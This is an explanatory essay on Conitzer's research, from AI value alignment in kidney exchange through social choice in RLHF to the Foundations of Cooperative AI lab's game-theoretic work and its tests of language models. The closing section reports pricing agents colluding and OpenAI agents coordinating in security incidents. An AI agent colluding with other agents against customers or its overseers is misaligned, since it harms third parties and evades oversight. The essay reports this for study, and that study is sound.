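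In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked the public how to break such ties. First, 100 people recruited online named characteristics that should or should not count. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behavior and general health came next. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each of 289 new participants chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs, making 8,092 choices in total.

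The team turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If two patients have scores p and q, the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability p/(p + q).

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
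| 30, drank heavily, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

By this formula, about 81 percent of people would choose the first patient over the second. That doesn't mean they consider the first patient's life four times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of transplants with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

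The team compared this algorithm with the ordinary one in 20 simulations of five years each. Both found matches for about 61.7 percent of pairs. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight types of patient alike, while the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change from this tie-breaking rule was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

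Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 made almost no difference, so the order of the patient types mattered rather than their exact scores. Because every participant judged every pair, that order is the same as the order by comparisons won. Ranking by comparisons won amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule, with the patient types as candidates.

The authors called the study a proof of concept and advised against using its weights in a real exchange without involving doctors, patients and donors. They acknowledged funding from the Future of Life Institute, the 2015 and 2018 NSF grants and other funders, but not from Conitzer's CAREER award.

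### When people change their answers

A survey that asks each question once can't show whether people would give the same answer on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), with Conitzer and other members of the kidney team, tested whether people's answers stayed the same. In two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, people chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order.

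In the second experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the choice. In controversial cases, they gave a different answer 12 to 14 percent of the time, and about 10 to 18 percent of the time across both experiments. One such case was a choice between a patient who would gain 25 years of life and another who would gain 20 but had waited longer and could work more afterwards. Answers changed more often when people found the choice difficult. Statistical models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions also made significantly different predictions.

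This is a bigger problem for a system that models each person separately than for one that pools thousands of answers, where random changes partly cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues didn't test whether the group's overall judgments stayed stable. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation and found a problem that pooling doesn't solve. Participants gave the same characteristics different weights, used different shortcuts to simplify the decision, and sometimes lacked confidence in their answers, none of which a single formula with fixed weights can capture.

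### Conflicting feedback for AI models

Chatbot developers combine human judgments on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. The standard version uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as the kidney study. It fits one set of scores to everyone, which treats disagreement between people as random error.

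In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They discuss properties such as independence of clones, which requires that adding a near-copy of an option not change the result.

The standard method can fail this test. Suppose three people prefer answer X to answer Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins. Now add Z, a slightly worse copy of Y, so that three people rank the answers X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. If everyone compares every pair, X wins 6 comparisons, Y wins 7 and Z wins 2. The Bradley-Terry model now gives Y the highest score, although a majority still prefers X to each of the others.

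One objection is that a fair vote can still produce a bad result. Conitzer himself told an interviewer in 2016 that moral judgments collected a hundred years earlier would have been much more racist and sexist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected, rather than combined preferences.

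As the voting research shows, people may also exaggerate their feedback or submit it from several accounts, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out a perfect remedy. The standard method also combines votes and has the same weaknesses, so these problems are a weak argument for keeping it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), a theoretical paper by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, compared how far the available methods can fall short of the highest average satisfaction, given only people's comparisons of answers. The best guarantee came from Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a probability distribution over answers that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time. The standard method's guarantee is at best about half as good, and it has no guarantee under some ways of choosing which answers to compare. In the example with five people, Nash learning always chooses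 X, with or without Z, so the two people who rank X last would get it every time.

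## From commitment to cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon

The 2018 NSF grant funded research on how to choose an AI agent's goals, its beliefs and the boundary between one agent and the next. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) explained the problem mostly with self-driving cars. A manufacturer may update all its cars together, using data each has recorded, so in many ways the whole fleet is one AI system. But owners may expect their own car to protect them first and to keep their location private. The designer has to decide where one agent ends and the next begins, and the answer can differ by task. The cars could share all their data but make selfish driving decisions, or the other way round.

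Conitzer proposed setting goals by asking several people how they value different outcomes and combining their answers. He suggested starting from the method for societal tradeoffs that he had developed with support from the CAREER award.

He also questioned how an agent should make decisions. Suppose two cars running the same algorithm meet, and each can drive aggressively or defensively. Each car does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Under causal decision theory, the standard in economics, an agent considers only what its action causes, so each car should drive aggressively. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its action indicates. Each car should then drive defensively, because the other will almost certainly make the same choice.

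When an AI agent forgets, its designer has to consider how it should form beliefs. Suppose a car's AI takes over only in emergencies and keeps no record of them. Half of all drivers are careful and have one emergency, and the other half are careless and have two. When the AI takes over, how likely is it that the driver is careful? One answer is 1/2, because half of all drivers are careful. Another is 1/3, because only one emergency in three involves a careful driver. Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem and still disagree about it. Conitzer suggested that a designer may not need to settle it, because in many settings an agent can make sound decisions by combining either 1/3 with causal decision theory or 1/2 with evidential decision theory.

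The same paper links these questions to the subject of the CAREER award. Whoever writes the algorithm for a fleet of cars commits every car to a strategy in advance. Conitzer pointed out that security agencies already use the best strategy to commit to rather than a Nash equilibrium, and he described agents that read each other's code as a related idea. He expected the best progress to come from building on restricted theories like those in security. The paper acknowledges the 2015 and 2018 NSF grants but not the CAREER award.

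### A lab with private money

In February 2022, Carnegie Mellon announced that Conitzer would return that fall to lead the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, the lab started with $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research in Basel and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation in London, the foundation's first major grant. The foundation dates its grant to 2021–2025 and says the purpose is to understand how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems".

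If the $3.5 million was meant to last three to five years, FOCAL began with between $0.7 million and $1.2 million a year, roughly seven to twelve times the CAREER award's average of about $100,000 a year.

The Basel center later became Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic Ventures. It still supported Conitzer's work in 2026, as did the Cooperative AI Foundation and a charitable fund of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

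The lab is privately funded, but its research program grew out of the 2018 NSF project. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Conitzer put "designing preferences, beliefs, and identities for artificial intelligence" first among FOCAL's research directions. In his slides for *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, he presents the 2019 paper as an early statement of the idea and refers readers to the new lab.

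### Why good agents can produce bad results

In his December 2023 talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer described two Amazon booksellers who let software set their prices. One program always charged slightly less than the other, which always charged about 1.27 times the first program's price. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about a quarter, until a book about flies cost about $24 million.

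Those programs were crude, but better ones can also fail. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, the lab's research agenda, describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent gets points equal to the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is 0 for both, which gives each agent 2 points and is the worst possible service, even though both agents care mainly about quality, as people want them to.

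Repeated dealings can prevent this, because an agent that cheats now may suffer for it later. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider that remedy fragile. In earlier experiments on social networks, Conitzer and a colleague had found that a gradual change in conditions could suddenly shift the group from full cooperation to none. The agenda also includes a new use for the disarmament games from Conitzer's Army-funded work at Duke. AI developers could take turns adding lines of code that rule out some of their agents' options.

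### Programs that read each other

The agenda's newer proposals use the fact that an AI agent, unlike a person, can meet a copy of itself, simulate its opponent or read its opponent's code. Suppose each of two players can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3.

| | Cooperate (pay) | Defect (keep) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (pay) | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect (keep) | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, so two ordinary players both defect and get nothing. If each player instead submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing, a Nash equilibrium of this new game is called a program equilibrium.

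The simplest program cooperates only if the opponent's program is identical to it. If both players submit this program, both get 2, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 0. But one extra space in one player's code would prevent cooperation, and agents from different developers will never match exactly.

Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in 2019. With a small probability, say 0.1, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, each may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. After ten runs on average, one of them cooperates without running its opponent. Each earlier run copies that choice, so both players always cooperate and get 2 each.

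A player can't gain by submitting a different program. If a rival program cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. The rival then earns 3(0.1 + 0.9q) − q, or 0.3 + 1.7q. A program that always defects earns 0.3 and one that always cooperates earns 2, so no rival earns more than 2. The two programs don't have to be identical. If one cooperates outright 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, they still always cooperate with each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld use 1 percent in their example, which leaves a program that always defects only 0.03 points but takes 100 runs on average.

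### Simulating a partner before trusting it

Sometimes only one side can simulate the other. In the trust game, player 1 can send $10 to player 2, who receives $30 and may send $15 back. Player 2 has no reason to return anything, so player 1 sends nothing.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), player 1 can pay to find out what player 2 will do. Suppose this costs $1. Player 1 can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because player 2 would then always return the money and the simulations would be a waste. Player 1 can't always trust blindly either. In the equilibrium with trade, player 1 simulates half the time and trusts blindly the other half, and player 2 keeps everything 10 percent of the time.

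At these rates, neither player can do better by switching strategies. Player 2 averages $15 either way, because returning the money leaves $15 for certain, while keeping it brings $30 if player 1 didn't check and nothing otherwise. Player 1 gains $3.50 on average either way. If simulation gets cheaper, player 2 cheats less. However, the equilibrium without trade remains, and in larger games it is computationally hard to tell whether simulation would help both players.

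Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe the game from player 2's side. An agent that has just received $30 may be in player 1's simulation, where returning the money persuades the real player 1 to send it. To decide whether to return it, the agent has to estimate the chance that it is being simulated, which is the same problem the forgetful car faces.

### Agreements that nobody has to regret

All these methods can leave several equilibria, and each player may prefer a different one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If both expect to win, neither will agree to a compromise.

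In 2021, while Conitzer was still at Duke, he and Oesterheld proposed safe Pareto improvements for people who send AI agents to play on their behalf. These are agreements that make nobody worse off however the original game would have gone, so the players needn't agree on a prediction. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give this example:

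| | Original game | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives player 1 8 points and player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for player 2, so player 2 would not normally concede. Under the agreement, the players first write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and reveal them together. If only player 1 wrote "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays back 3 of the 8 points, which leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which averages −2 each.

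The agreement keeps some chance of a crash because otherwise writing "dare" would be safer and the players would do it more often. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives stay in proportion and the players should choose as they would have before. If each player would have dared one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

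This reasoning assumes that players treat games with the same structure alike and that they can bind themselves to the agreement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), players bind themselves through programs. If their usual programs would reach a wasteful result, programs that recognize each other replace that result with one that is better for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies instead on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

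### Commitment with payments

The research on payments continues the work on commitment from the CAREER years. In an example from a 2026 paper by the lab, player 1 can take a safe action worth 1 point or a helpful action worth nothing to player 1 and up to 10 points to player 2. Without payments, no commitment by player 2 makes the helpful action worthwhile for player 1. But player 2 can promise to pay 5 points for it, and then both end up with 5. To maximize its own points, player 2 would promise only slightly more than 1 point and keep almost 9.

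Sauerberg and Oesterheld published work on commitments with payments in 2024. Economists had shown in 2005 that when both sides can make such promises independently, the promises don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the type of game in the pay-1-give-3 example. Oesterheld, Conitzer and a colleague therefore studied other forms of side payment in 2025.

In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld use linear programs, as Conitzer and Sandholm did in 2006, to find the best safe improvement in polynomial time. They tested several kinds of agreement on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made safe improvements considerably more frequent and larger, but they also made it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, since every point one player gains can come from the other.

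### Testing language models

FOCAL has also tested whether language models cooperate when game theory says they can. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, with Conitzer as a senior author, had six models from 2024 and 2025 play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They then compared several ways of encouraging cooperation:

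- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but see a record of what the new partner did before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a contract could require a player who defects alone to give 2 points to the other player. With the payoffs in this study, this contract makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

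The table gives the players' average gain as a share of what full cooperation would have brought. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Method | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not calculated |
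| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among rational players. All four can also leave everyone defecting, so the theory doesn't predict which will work best. The weak results for reputation were a surprise, and they got worse when models had more information about the past. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Conitzer also co-authored, links longer recall to less cooperation too.

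Some failures came from poor play rather than selfishness. GPT-4o, the oldest model, sometimes identified the best action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It reached only 24 percent under mediation, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached at least 85 percent. The results after selection were near-perfect partly because such players had disappeared. Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single pairing.

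### How much agents can see of each other

Program equilibrium requires each side to read or run the other's program and to know that this program will make the decision. Companies have good reasons not to allow that. For example, a buyer who could run the seller's agent in private could find the lowest price it would accept. In his 2023 talk, Conitzer called the basic idea "very theoretical and probably very brittle".

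One reply is that some agents will be open-source anyway. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds whose donors insist on open-source software. Each fund has $10,000 and values a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 points and a dollar spent cleaning its own town at 3. If both clean their own towns, each gets 30,000 points. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because each also values the other's donation. Programs that can read each other's code could achieve the better result.

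Another reply is that an agent needn't expose everything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study from outside the lab, language models wrote short programs to play for them. The programs read each other's code, and the population settled close to program equilibria. The other side has to understand only the short program, not the model that wrote it. Agents may also cooperate without reading any code, because they know they are similar. Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues showed in 2023 that learning systems can do this.

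The best results in *CoopEval* relied on a trusted mediator or an enforceable contract. People already use both, and neither requires access to code. The case for methods that only AI agents can use is still mostly theoretical.

### When cooperation harms others

Cooperation among agents can also hurt everyone else, as Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge in their agenda. Customers want companies to compete on price, and pricing algorithms that cooperate are a cartel. Calvano and colleagues found that learning agents settled on collusive prices without being programmed to, a result that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) relates to language models. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, discuss recent security incidents in which OpenAI agents worked together. In one, which involved the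 model-sharing platform Hugging Face, some agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group.

Conitzer and Oesterheld reply that the theory can also help prevent cooperation, since it identifies the conditions that make cooperation possible. A regulator could, for example, look for sellers that interact repeatedly or use copies of the same software. That is a fair defense of the theory, but it doesn't make the tools safe. A contract that helps two agents avoid wasteful conflict could also help them fix prices, and the scores in *CoopEval* count only the players' own points. Tewolde and colleagues mention collusion as a risk and advise caution in using their results.

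To prevent unwanted cooperation, developers also need to know why it happens. Perrault and Wilder point out that the OpenAI agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or helped similar agents only because they shared a goal. An agent of the first kind should keep helping a copy even when their rewards conflict, while one of the second kind should stop. Perrault and Wilder propose experiments that vary the rewards and what an agent knows about its partner. In a first trial, they found that different models cooperated for different reasons, and that changing the task description could change a model's behavior dramatically.
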